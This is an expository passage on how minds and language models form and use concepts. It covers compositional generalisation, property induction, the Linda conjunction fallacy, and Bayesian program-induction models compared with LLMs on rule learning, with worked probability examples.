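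Twenty-five people saw 14 examples, without being told these rules, and then had to produce the circles for ten new phrases. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Lake and Baroni trained the network, a standard transformer (the design behind language models), on 100,000 problems with different rules. Given the same examples as the people and no further training, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into its training answers, so the match in overall accuracy is partly by design. On other tests, the network failed when it needed structures more complex than those in its training.

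Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that this falls short of human-like systematicity. They found that 179 of the 200 test problems used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if you ignore which word stood for which rule. The network could therefore have memorized patterns and learned only to fill in the labels. When they ran the published network ten times on each question, its accuracy on its three worst problems was only 41%, 52% and 54%.

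In the worst of these, the examples included several uses of a word meaning "three times" but only one use of a word meaning "twice", in a phrase that combined both words and produced six circles. Since six is twice three, the meaning of "twice" could be inferred, but the network kept confusing the two words. It also sometimes grouped the words of a phrase differently for different colors, although the structure was the same.

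The overlap with training is a strong criticism, because it concerns nearly the whole test. The three worst problems out of 200 are weaker evidence. Woydt and colleagues did not give those problems to people, and Lake and Baroni's participants also got about one answer in five wrong. Woydt and colleagues' main point is that a person who misunderstands a rule usually misapplies it consistently, whereas the network's errors sometimes followed no rule at all. They think networks need to check their guesses against the examples and correct them, and they cite language models trained to reason before answering as progress in that direction.

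A higher score would probably not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an architecture in which systematicity "couldn't but hold". They cited evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. A network that becomes systematic after 100,000 practice problems shows that the ability can be learned, but not that people have to learn it.

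None of these artificial languages tests whether a model understands a phrase like "apartment dog". Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim tested something closer to this in 2024 by asking questions such as whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence. Many of their adjective–noun pairs were new to people and models alike. The largest language models drew the same conclusions as people when the context determined the answer, even for new pairs. Without context, people's answers vary, and the models matched the distribution of those answers on at most 75% of the pairs. Those models are more than two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current ones. The results do suggest that a model can combine unfamiliar concepts sensibly and still differ from people on cases where people disagree with each other.

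## Reasoning from uncertain evidence

Someone who learns that robins carry a certain enzyme will probably conclude that other birds carry it too. In *property induction* tasks, people learn that one or more categories have a property and judge whether another category has it. Most experiments use properties that people know almost nothing about, such as "has enzyme X132", so the answers depend on what people know about the animals. The task suits both accounts of concepts because it can be treated as judging how similar the animals are or how probable the conclusion is given the evidence.

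People reliably find it more convincing that dolphins have an enzyme if seals have it than if horses do, because seals are more like dolphins. They also generalize more readily to all birds from robins than from penguins, because robins are more typical. Varied evidence helps too, so people find it more convincing that all mammals have the enzyme if seals and squirrels do than if horses and rhinos do.

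### Similarity and coverage

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, explained these patterns with similarity alone. In their model, the strength of an argument is a weighted sum of two quantities:

$$\text{strength}=\alpha\,\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{coverage}$$

Similarity is how much the animal in the conclusion resembles the closest animal in the premises. Coverage is an average over the smallest familiar category that includes every animal mentioned. It averages each member's similarity to the closest animal in the premises. If the conclusion is about a whole category, such as all mammals, the two quantities are the same.

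Suppose the only mammals are horses, rhinos, seals, dolphins, squirrels and mice. An animal's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.8 to its partner (horse and rhino, seal and dolphin, squirrel and mouse) and 0.3 to the others. If horses and rhinos have the enzyme, coverage is (1 + 1 + 4 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.53. If seals and squirrels have it, dolphins and mice are each similar to one of the premise animals, and coverage rises to (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.70. The model explains typicality in the same way, since penguins are unlike most birds and so cover them poorly. It needs only a similarity for each pair of animals, which a vector space could supply.

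### A prior over properties

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, treat the same task as Bayesian inference. A hypothesis is a set of animals that might share the property. With cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys there are 16 such sets, and the prior favors sets that keep cheetahs with lions and gorillas with monkeys. If cheetahs have the property and monkeys don't, only four sets remain:

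| Animals with the property | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetahs | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Cheetahs and gorillas | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cheetahs and lions | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Cheetahs, lions and gorillas | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Each posterior is the prior divided by 0.19, the sum of the four priors. Adding the posteriors in the two rows that include lions gives a probability of 0.68 that lions have the property, and adding those in the two rows that include gorillas gives 0.32.

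With 50 animals there are more than a quadrillion sets, so nobody could write down the priors one by one. Kemp and Tenenbaum generate them from a family tree and a random process. The process draws a number for each animal so that close relatives tend to get similar numbers, and an animal has the property if its number is above zero. Distant relatives can still share a property by chance, and close relatives can differ. A program learned the tree from a table of 85 features of 50 animals.

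They tested the model on five sets of arguments from earlier experiments. In two of these, people had sorted the arguments from weakest to strongest, and in the others they had rated how probable each conclusion was. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at between 0.85 and 0.96. Osherson and colleagues' model did about as well when it used people's own similarity ratings, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.95. It did worse on some sets when it computed similarity from the same table of features that the tree model used.

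A model that used a two-dimensional space instead of the tree did as well on some sets of arguments, but reached only 0.64 on those that drew conclusions about all mammals from varied premises. Sea mammals are far from the rest, while hoofed animals, primates and rodents are about equally far from one another, and two dimensions can't represent both facts at once. Word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

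For other questions, a map is a better structure than a tree. Kemp and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank arguments about which American cities have a certain type of Native American artifact beneath them. Predictions from a prior based on a map had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 with people's rankings, compared with 0.39 to 0.67 for a tree. Osherson and colleagues' model reached at most 0.64, although it used similarities taken from maps that the participants had drawn. It treated Denver, Durham and Seattle as better evidence about all cities than Boston, Orlando and San Francisco, which lie nearer the edges of the country. But when Kemp and Tenenbaum used the same similarities in the Bayesian calculation, the correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.89, so the weakness was in the model's rule for combining the similarities.

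### Tough skin and infected lions

Similarity fails to predict people's inferences when they know how a property comes about. For example, people are more willing to infer that elephants have skin that resists penetration better than most synthetic fibers when told that squirrels do than when told that rhinos do, even though elephants are more like rhinos. If even squirrels have such skin, the standard must be low. Kemp and Tenenbaum modeled this with a line that ranks animals by toughness, assuming that tougher animals are more likely to have the property. On four sets of such arguments, about animals and about graduates' salaries, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at between 0.88 and 0.96. When the model kept the line but assumed only that neighbors share properties, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.57.

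A vector space could provide the line, as it did when Grand and colleagues projected word vectors onto lines for size and danger. But the inference from squirrels also needs a rule that treats a surprising case as strong evidence, and distance along the line doesn't provide one.

The models differ most clearly on causal inferences. Patrick Shafto and colleagues taught people which species eat which in two small ecosystems, then asked them about a disease or a gene. In the causal model, each species catches the disease from an outside source with probability 0.1, and each predator catches it from an infected prey species with probability 0.6. If gazelles are infected, lions escape infection only by avoiding both routes, so the probability that lions are infected is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The inference from lions to gazelles is weaker. Both are infected with probability 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, and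 lions are infected without gazelles with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so if lions are infected, the probability that gazelles are too is 0.064 / 0.154 = 0.42. A symmetrical measure of similarity has to give both inferences the same strength.

| Correlation with people's ratings | Disease, island | Disease, mammals | Gene, island | Gene, mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model over the food web | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
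| Family tree | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Food web, neighbors share properties | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.37 | −0.10 |

The same people reasoned about the same species in both cases, so no single set of distances between species can account for both sets of answers. The third row also shows that knowing which species are linked is not quite enough, because the direction of the links matters too.

Kemp and Tenenbaum's models cover a few dozen categories that researchers prepared by hand. *Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (Bhatia, 2023) instead combines representations from language models with psychologists' theories of induction. The combination reproduced several standard findings and gave humanlike answers to arguments about thousands of everyday categories and properties. Bhatia reported that leading language models did not reproduce the human patterns without such a theory. This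 is good evidence that vectors can hold the knowledge that induction requires, but the rules for using that knowledge came from psychology.

Language models without an added theory have improved since GPT-3, which matched people mainly where similarity was enough. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) found that GPT-4 matched people on almost all the patterns tested. It did not reproduce the pattern in which an extra premise weakens an argument. For example, people may be less sure that all birds have a property after hearing that crows, peacocks and rabbits have it than after hearing only that crows and peacocks do. Osherson and colleagues' model explains this, because adding rabbits widens the category the premises must cover from birds to animals. Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree model cannot explain it, because under its prior another positive case never makes the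 property less likely elsewhere.

### Linda

In the best-known problem from research on probability judgment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read that Linda is 31, single and outspoken, and was concerned with social justice as a student. They then judge which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of students chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

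$$P(\text{teller and feminist})\le P(\text{teller})$$

Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction error* or conjunction fallacy. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins recounts that when researchers asked 60 people which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% still made the error. This counts against the suspicion that people make it only because they don't take "probable" in the mathematical sense.

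Word vectors produce the error without any special assumption. Suppose the description of Linda and the word "feminist" are both at (1, 0), and "bank teller" is at (0, 1). Averaging the two words puts "feminist bank teller" at (0.5, 0.5). The cosine with the description is then 1 for "feminist", 0.71 for "feminist bank teller" and 0 for "bank teller", which matches how people typically rank them. This happens because a combination can be closer to the description than one of its parts is. Hampton's participants may have blended concepts in a similar way when they judged sports that are games.

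In *Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics*, Bhatia tested the general idea with real word vectors and found that the relatedness of question and answer predicted people's responses in many judgment tasks.

A probabilistic program that answers exactly can't rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If it simulates 100 people who fit her description and five are bank tellers, any feminist bank tellers must be among those five. Defenders of a probabilistic mind therefore look for the error in how people get an answer from their mental model.

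### Noise and small samples

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting those that fit, but miscount each case with some probability d. A case that fits is counted with probability 1 − d, and one that doesn't is counted with probability d, so the average estimate is

$$(1-2d)\,P(A)+d$$

Suppose the true probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, the true probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04, and d is 0.1. The average estimate for bank teller is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14. A conjunction is harder to check, so let d be 0.12 for it. The average estimate for feminist bank teller is then 0.76 × 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.15, which is higher.

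Suppose the second trait is also improbable for Linda, with a probability of 0.05, and is independent of the job. The conjunction then has a true probability of 0.0025 and an average estimate of 0.12, so the error should become less common. John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon found this pattern in 1996. The error rate was as high as 85% when one part was likely and the other unlikely, and as low as 10% when both were unlikely. The vector account also predicts this pattern, because the average of two traits unrelated to the description is equally unrelated to it.

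Costello and Watts's main evidence is a sum in which the noise nearly cancels. For any two events,

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

When people's estimates were combined as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the result was close to zero on average, as probability theory requires, even though the same people made conjunction errors. This result is impressive, but it doesn't rule out averaging. Someone who answered both the "and" and "or" questions with the average of P(A) and P(B) would also get exactly zero. So would someone who moved from that average toward the lower probability for "and" and equally far toward the higher one for "or".

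In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater gave the noise a purpose. On their account people imagine a small number of cases, N, count the S cases that fit, and then correct for the smallness of the sample:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

Without the correction, someone who imagined eight cases and found no bank tellers would conclude that Linda could not be one. With β = 1, the estimate is 1/10. Feminist bank tellers are harder to imagine, so a person might stop after six cases. If none of those fits, the estimate is 1/8, and Linda's being a feminist bank teller seems more probable than her being a bank teller. For single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, the average predictions of Zhu and colleagues' model have the same form as those of Costello and Watts's. The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability of being a feminist given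 that one is a bank teller, and Zhu and colleagues' model fitted people's average judgments better in two experiments.

Both replies assume that estimates for conjunctions are noisier or based on fewer samples. With equal noise, the average estimate for the conjunction can't exceed that for the single event, so chance should reverse the order no more than about half the time, which is less often than people do in the Linda problem. The assumption is plausible, but much of the explanation depends on it, and the description of Linda affects the predictions only through the probabilities that a theorist assigns to it. A word-vector account derives the effect of the description from text, but it would need something else to explain why people get so many other probabilities roughly right.

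### The charge of choosing models to fit

Kemp and Tenenbaum use one inference procedure throughout, but they need different priors for enzymes, artifacts, tough skin and diseases. In 2013 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized this kind of freedom in probabilistic models of thought generally. They objected that researchers choose the prior, the likelihood and the rule for turning beliefs into answers separately for each task, and that other reasonable choices can fit much worse. They also argued that researchers publish tasks in which people look rational and pass over similar ones in which they don't. For example, a simulation with noisy physics predicts people's judgments of whether a tower of blocks will fall, but people make well-documented mistakes about balance beams and about the path of a ball leaving a curved tube.

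Noah Goodman and five colleagues, including Tenenbaum, replied in 2015 that some of the individual criticisms were useful but that they saw no systematic problem. They argued that each model is an explicit hypothesis that further experiments can reject, and that a model can be probabilistic without implying that people reason optimally. They also defended the common assumption that people give an answer more often the more probable they think it is, on the grounds that psychologists use it well beyond Bayesian models.

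The charge applies more to some of the evidence than to the rest. Gerstenberg and Goodman explained their one failed prediction about table tennis only after seeing the ratings. The objection is weaker against Shafto and colleagues' disease experiment, because the participants had learned the food web that the model used, and the causal model predicted judgments about genes poorly, as expected. The models don't explain how a person knows to use the food web for a question about a disease and the family tree for one about a gene. Wong and colleagues' system relies largely on a language model to make that choice.

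### Training a language model on a program's answers

If language models have learned to reason from uncertain evidence, their beliefs should shift by the right amount as evidence accumulates. In a study published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested this with flight recommendations. The language model saw which flights a simulated user chose over several rounds and had to predict the next choice. A hand-written Bayesian assistant kept improving as it learned the user's preferences, but the language models did not improve in the same way. Qiu and colleagues then trained them to imitate the assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. After this training, the language models did better at recommending flights and at other recommendation tasks with a similar structure.

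Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the single assistant with a different program for every story. A strong language model invented nearly 15,000 situations in sports, healthcare and everyday life, with about 60,000 questions, and a language model translated each situation into a probabilistic program. Running the program gave a posterior for each question, such as how strong a player called Jamal is on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, to assign the same probabilities to the numbers they might give as an answer. If p_k is the program's probability for answer k and p̂_k is the language model's, training minimizes

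$$-\sum_k p_k\log\hat p_k$$

which is smallest when the two distributions are identical. Before training, Llama put its probability in uneven lumps, often on multiples of ten. Training on the whole distribution worked better than training on its average.

To check that the models had learned more than a set of story templates, Zhang and colleagues tested them on patterns of results absent from the training stories, such as a player who usually wins but loses once. On the sports stories that Wong and colleagues had given to people, Llama's answers accounted for more of the variation in people's average answers after training (R² rose from 0.509 to 0.775). Wong and colleagues' programs had reached 0.769. Training on sports stories alone also moved Llama's answers on medical stories closer to the programs' answers.

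The training also improved Llama's calibration on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. This improvement suggests that the model learned something general about uncertainty.

Even before training, Llama was closer to the programs' answers than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, was. Zhang and colleagues count distance from the programs' answers as error, but a language model wrote those programs. The comparison with people is more reliable, although it covers only sports.

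After training, Llama matches people as well as the programs do, without writing or running a program. Close agreement with a probabilistic program therefore doesn't by itself show that a reasoner is running one. A network can also learn to match people without being taught by a program. In a rule-learning experiment reported by The Debrief, Gemma-7B, a small Google model trained directly on people's answers, explained 84.8% of the variance in answers to new problems, more than a Bayesian model did.

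## Learning a new concept from a few examples

The people in these experiments already had the concepts of strength and infection, and had to judge how strong Jamal was or whether the lions were infected. A child who hears "cow" for the first time has to work out which concept the word expresses. A few examples are never enough to be certain, because a brown cow in a field is also an animal, a brown thing and a thing in a field.

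In the probabilistic language of thought, people learn a new concept by *program induction*, searching for the program that best explains the examples. A grammar generates candidate programs, shorter programs get higher priors, and Bayes' rule updates each program's probability as examples arrive.

### Four candidate rules

Suppose a learner wants to know what the made-up word "wudsy" means, and the grammar can combine the features BLUE and CIRCLE with "and" and "or". Each symbol in a rule halves the rule's weight, so "blue" and "circle" start with a weight of 1/2 each, and the three-symbol rules "blue and circle" and "blue or circle" start with 1/8 each. A teacher says that a blue circle is wudsy and a blue square is not, and the teacher's labels are right with probability 0.95.

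The rule "circle" agrees with both labels, so its weight becomes 1/2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.451. "Blue and circle" also agrees with both, so its weight becomes 1/8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.113. "Blue" mislabels the square, so its weight drops to 1/2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.024, and the weight of "blue or circle" drops to 0.006. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.594, gives the posteriors. Then the teacher says that a red circle is not wudsy.

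| Rule | Prior weight | After the blue circle and the blue square | After the red circle too |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| circle | 1/2 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| blue and circle | 1/8 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| blue or circle | 1/8 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

After two examples, "circle" was more probable than "blue and circle" only because it is shorter. The red circle contradicts "circle", so the longer rule becomes more probable. "Circle" keeps a posterior of 0.15 because the teacher may have made a mistake.

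To predict whether a new object is wudsy, the learner adds up the posteriors of the rules that accept it. After two examples, the probability for a red circle is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. After three, the probability is 1 for a blue circle, 0.15 each for a blue square and a red circle, and 0 for a red square. Each rule gives a yes or no, but the predictions are graded because the learner is uncertain which rule is right.

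Uncertainty about which rule is correct makes judgments graded, which partly answers the old complaint that rules can't explain graded categories. But this gradation disappears as examples accumulate and one rule becomes much more probable than the others. People who have known for decades what an even number is still rate some even numbers as better examples than others.

### The Rational Rules model

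The best-known model of this kind comes from *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008). Its grammar represents a concept as a list of alternative definitions, each a list of conditions. It builds a rule through a series of choices: whether to add another definition, whether to add another condition, which feature the condition mentions, and what value that feature should have.

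Halving the weight for each symbol was an arbitrary decision. Goodman and colleagues avoid such decisions by treating the probability of each choice as unknown and averaging over all possible settings. The posterior of a rule F given labeled examples E is then

$$P(F\mid E)\;\propto\;\Big[\prod_{Y}\beta\big(C_Y(F)+1\big)\Big]\;e^{-b\,Q(F)}$$

The product is the prior. Y runs over the kinds of choice, and C_Y(F) lists how often the grammar took each option of that kind while building F. The function β, called the multinomial beta function, gets smaller as the counts grow. For two whole numbers it is

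$$\beta(m,n)=\frac{(m-1)!\,(n-1)!}{(m+n-1)!}$$

The last factor is the likelihood. Q(F) is the number of examples the rule gets wrong, and b sets how much each mistake lowers the rule's weight. In the "wudsy" example, a mistake divides a rule's weight by 19 relative to a correct answer, so b is the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9.

For objects with four features, each either 0 or 1, the grammar writes the rule "feature 1 is 0" by adding one sense and stopping, then adding one condition and stopping. Each of these two steps contributes β(2, 2) = 1/6. Picking one of four features contributes 1/4 and picking one of two values contributes 1/2, so the prior is 1/288. For "features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0", the same calculation gives about one in 17 million. If the second half mentions feature 1 again instead of feature 2, the prior is almost three times as high, because the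 formula gives a higher probability to rules that reuse a feature. Goodman and colleagues use this to explain why people learning a category tend to attend to only a few features.

A classic set of nine labeled objects illustrates the balance between simplicity and accuracy. The rule "feature 1 is 0" gets seven of the nine right, and a longer rule gets all nine. When b, the penalty for each mislabeled object, is 1, single-feature rules are much more probable. When b is 6, the longer rule has a posterior of 0.059, compared with 0.027 for "feature 1 is 0". Seeing the same nine objects six times has the same effect as multiplying b by six, so the model moves from a rough rule to an exact one with practice.

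Goodman and colleagues report that their model closely matches people's judgments in several well-known experiments, both individually and on average. They suspect that each person holds only one rule or a few, drawn at random from the posterior. If so, after the first two "wudsy" examples, about 77 learners in 100 would accept a red circle and the rest would reject it, so the average would look graded even though each learner's concept was all-or-nothing.

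### Learning from positive examples

Adults often tell children that an animal is a cat, but rarely add that it isn't a giraffe. Positive examples can be enough to learn a category if they are random members of it, because a narrow category makes each of its members a more probable example than a broad category does.

Suppose someone hears that 16 belongs to a category of numbers from 2 to 100. That range has 50 even numbers and six powers of two, so the likelihood of 16 is 1/50 under "even" and 1/6 under "powers of two". If "even" is ten times as probable beforehand, the two are now about equally likely, and the learner's guesses about other numbers will be vague. If the learner then hears 8, 2 and 64, each new example multiplies the odds in favor of powers of two by another 50/6, bringing them to about 480 to 1, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

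In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argued that following a rule and judging by similarity are special cases of one Bayesian process. Whether people seem to follow a rule or judge by similarity depends on which hypotheses remain plausible given the examples.

### Finding the basic operations

A prior that favors short rules depends on the language in which the learner writes them. In a language with only "and", "or" and "not", the rule "red or square, but not both" takes nine symbols: "red and not square or not red and square". If each symbol halves a rule's prior weight, this rule has a weight of 1/512, and "red or square" has 1/8. If the language also has a single symbol for "one or the other but not both", usually written XOR, the two rules are equally short. NAND ("not both") alone can express all of these rules, though most of them become long.

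*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) presents a method for inferring which logical operations are basic in people's mental language from how hard they find different rules to learn. If people find the XOR rule harder to learn than the "or" rule, that is evidence that their mental language has no single symbol for XOR. With data on enough rules, researchers can compare whole candidate languages by how well each predicts people's learning curves.

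The experiment used 112 rules for which objects counted as "wudsy". People saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, color and shape. For each set, they picked the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the right answers. They saw 25 sets, or about 75 objects in total. Of the rules, 34 needed only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 needed quantifiers such as "every" and "there is", because whether an object was wudsy depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object".

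The model that best fit people's learning had more logical connectives than people strictly need, and quantifiers over objects but not over properties of objects. Piantadosi and colleagues cautioned that most everyday concepts may not be rules. Piantadosi later became a leading defender of the view that concepts are vectors.

### Programs that draw

Program induction can learn more than rules that sort objects. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied it to handwriting. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that includes the pen strokes as well as the images. In the model, the concept of a character is a program that draws it, as Parab (2026) explains in *Towards a universal language of concepts*. A more general program assembles parts, sub-parts and spatial relations into new characters, and each character's program produces a slightly different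 drawing every time it runs. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, the model looks for a program that could have drawn it. It was as accurate as people at learning from a single example, and more accurate than the deep neural networks of the time.

Neural networks soon did well on the one-example test too, often in an easier version that mixed characters from different alphabets. *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, by Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs, studied more abstract patterns in objects with several parts. A concept might be "ABA", in which the first and last parts match, whatever they are. Such a rule needs a variable because the same unknown part has to fill two places. Their model matched how people extended these concepts to new objects more closely than two versions of an exemplar model did, including one that compared the objects using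 features from a deep network.

### People, programs and language models on the same rules

The 84.8% result for Gemma-7B comes from Piantadosi and colleagues' task. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave ten language models written descriptions of the objects ("small blue rectangle") along with the correct labels for earlier sets. They compared the results with people's answers and with a refitted version of Piantadosi and colleagues' model that included quantifiers, which they call the probabilistic language of thought (PLoT) model. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

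| | Rules with connectives only | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| PLoT model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

The language models learned each rule from the examples in their input, without changing their connection weights. This partly answers the worry that vectors can't explain learning from a few examples. But in a shorter version of the task, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 70.9% on the quantifier rules, while people scored 75.3%. A score in the seventies is therefore not much evidence that a model has found such a rule.

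Accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a model learns as people do. The PLoT model learned the quantifier rules considerably better than people did, which counts against it as a model of people. Loo and colleagues therefore compared, for each object, the share of people who called it wudsy with the probability a model gave to that answer. They trained Gemma further on people's answers, and it explained 84.8% of the variance on new lists of objects. Rule by rule, its fit was significantly closer than the PLoT model's. When a surprising object made people's accuracy dip, Gemma's usually dipped too. Training Gemma on the correct labels instead raised its accuracy to 92.7%, but it then explained only 57.6% of the variance, so the closer fit doesn't come merely from learning the rules.

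The comparison between the two models was uneven, because Loo and colleagues' training adjusted about 2% of Gemma's billions of parameters, far more values than they could adjust in the PLoT model. Still, Gemma learned more than how to handle particular rules, because the fit was no worse on 20 rules left out of the training, which reused ingredients from the other 92. On rules about having the majority or minority color, which use a new ingredient, the trained model behaved almost exactly like the untrained one. Adding the minority rule to the training raised the variance explained on the majority rule only from 0 to 22%.

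To find out what rules a language model uses, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labeling each set. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time, so it probably used the rule to choose them. But its rules differed from the PLoT model's.

| True rule | GPT-4's final rule | PLoT model's final rule |
|---|---|---|
| circle or blue | blue, or a yellow or green circle | circle or blue |
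| circle or blue, but not both | a large green or medium yellow circle | a circle if and only if it is yellow or green |
| same color as all other objects of the same shape | blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle | no object has the same shape but a different color |

GPT-4 tended to string together features of the objects it had seen. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the connective rules and none of the quantifier rules, compared with 82.4% and 22.7% for the PLoT model. Nobody knows which model's rules are more like people's. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for their rules, but the descriptions were much vaguer than the participants' choices. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also string together features instead of using quantifiers, which would explain why the PLoT model predicts people less well on quantifier rules.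 But people did learn "same color as another object", which the trained Gemma never did.

Loo and colleagues conclude that a language model may be a new theory of logical thought, rather than just another way to run the PLoT model. Their argument is weakened by its reliance on results from two different language models. Gemma matched people closely but did not output its rules, while GPT-4 output its rules but in a later test explained only 48.4% of the variance in people's answers.

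Both models are also old. Loo and colleagues collected GPT-4's answers in April 2024, and when they tried again in March 2025, the same version did worse, probably because OpenAI had changed it. GPT-4's failure to find rules with quantifiers is weak evidence of what current language models can do.

### Hypotheses in English

PLoT models need a theorist to choose the grammar. In 2023 the computer scientist Kevin Ellis instead used a language model to generate candidate concepts in plain English, and Bayes' rule to weigh them against the examples. Ellis found that the probabilities the language model assigned to descriptions were a good prior for the hypotheses people come up with. On its own, GPT-4 did far worse than people in Ellis's version of the "wudsy" task, though Loo and colleagues got much better results from it with a different prompt.

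*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), from Ellis's group, extends this. Each hypothesis has an English description, which determines its prior, and a piece of Python code, which is run on the examples to get the likelihood. In the number experiments, each additional word in the description divides the prior by e, so the prior for "square numbers bigger than 20" is about 20 times lower than for "square numbers".

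The model keeps a small set of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 receives the current hypotheses and all the evidence and suggests revisions. The model then reweights the hypotheses, drops improbable ones and duplicates good ones. The order of the examples therefore matters, as it does for people. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first conclude that the category is numbers around 30, and mostly stick to that when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An ideal Bayesian learner would give the same answer in both cases, because the examples are the same. A learner who has already discarded "multiples of three" can't easily get it back. In one experiment, people also had to memorize other numbers, which made them stick to their first idea more. The model does the same when it keeps 20 hypotheses instead of 70.

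Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested their model on 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers, which people learn from a series of inputs and outputs. The best earlier model searched through as many as 500,000 programs for each new example, while theirs searched through five and predicted much better which procedures people find hard.

The same method can choose what to ask by picking the question whose answer will, on average, change the learner's beliefs most. After the first two "wudsy" examples, the learner would learn nothing by asking about another blue circle, because all four rules accept it. Asking about a red circle is best, because rules with a total posterior probability of 0.77 accept it and the others reject it. In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of colored shapes, learn whether each one follows a hidden rule, and after seven rounds judge eight new arrangements.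 Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model predicted people's judgments better than a Bayesian model that other researchers had designed for the game.

The model matched people best with a moderate amount of computation and worse with more. This is expected if people consider only a few hypotheses, but the amount of computation is also another quantity the theorist can adjust. GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote, so its suggestions are humanlike from the start. The results are therefore better evidence about how people choose among ideas than about where the ideas come from.

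Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't learn anything the language model doesn't already understand. They say it is probably a poor account of quick learning that people can't put into words, and they think a network trained by meta-learning may be a better model of that. They also leave open whether hypotheses of this kind suit a concept such as CHAIR, which people find hard to define. They deliberately left out language models trained to reason at length, so their model's advantage over GPT-4 alone may not extend to those.

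### Whether learners already had the concept

From 1975 on, Fodor made several versions of an argument that challenges all these models. He argued that to learn a concept, someone has to form a hypothesis about what it is and test it. To test the hypothesis that "wudsy" means "blue and circle", the learner must already be able to think "blue and circle". In the worked example, that rule started with a weight of 1/8, and the examples only changed the weight. Fodor called this fixing a belief, and denied that it was learning a concept.

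Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions of Fodor's argument that concepts are innate. In 1975 Fodor argued only that nobody can learn a *primitive* concept, one that the learner couldn't already express using other concepts. In 1981 he added that nearly all single-word concepts are primitive, because attempts to define them fail. He concluded that people have concepts such as CARBURETOR innately, even if it takes some experience to activate them. By 2008 he held that people can't learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, since anyone who can test that hypothesis already has the concept. The argument also applies to neural networks, because the possible settings of a network's weights exist before training starts and training only selects among them.

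Many replies rely on particular cases. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children get number concepts by linking the list of counting words to their grasp of very small sets, but critics answer that a child who can do this could already express numbers. The philosopher Michael Deigan pointed out in 2022 that many Bayesian models draw their hypotheses at random. Such a learner might never come across a particular hypothesis, and can't reliably return to it until the hypothesis has a label, so it is odd to say that the learner had the concept all along.

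Rule and Piantadosi give a more general answer, arguing that human minds are already *universal*, able to carry out any computation that any machine can, given enough time and memory. The grid of cells that can simulate any program shows how little this requires. If so, learning can't expand what a person could think in principle.

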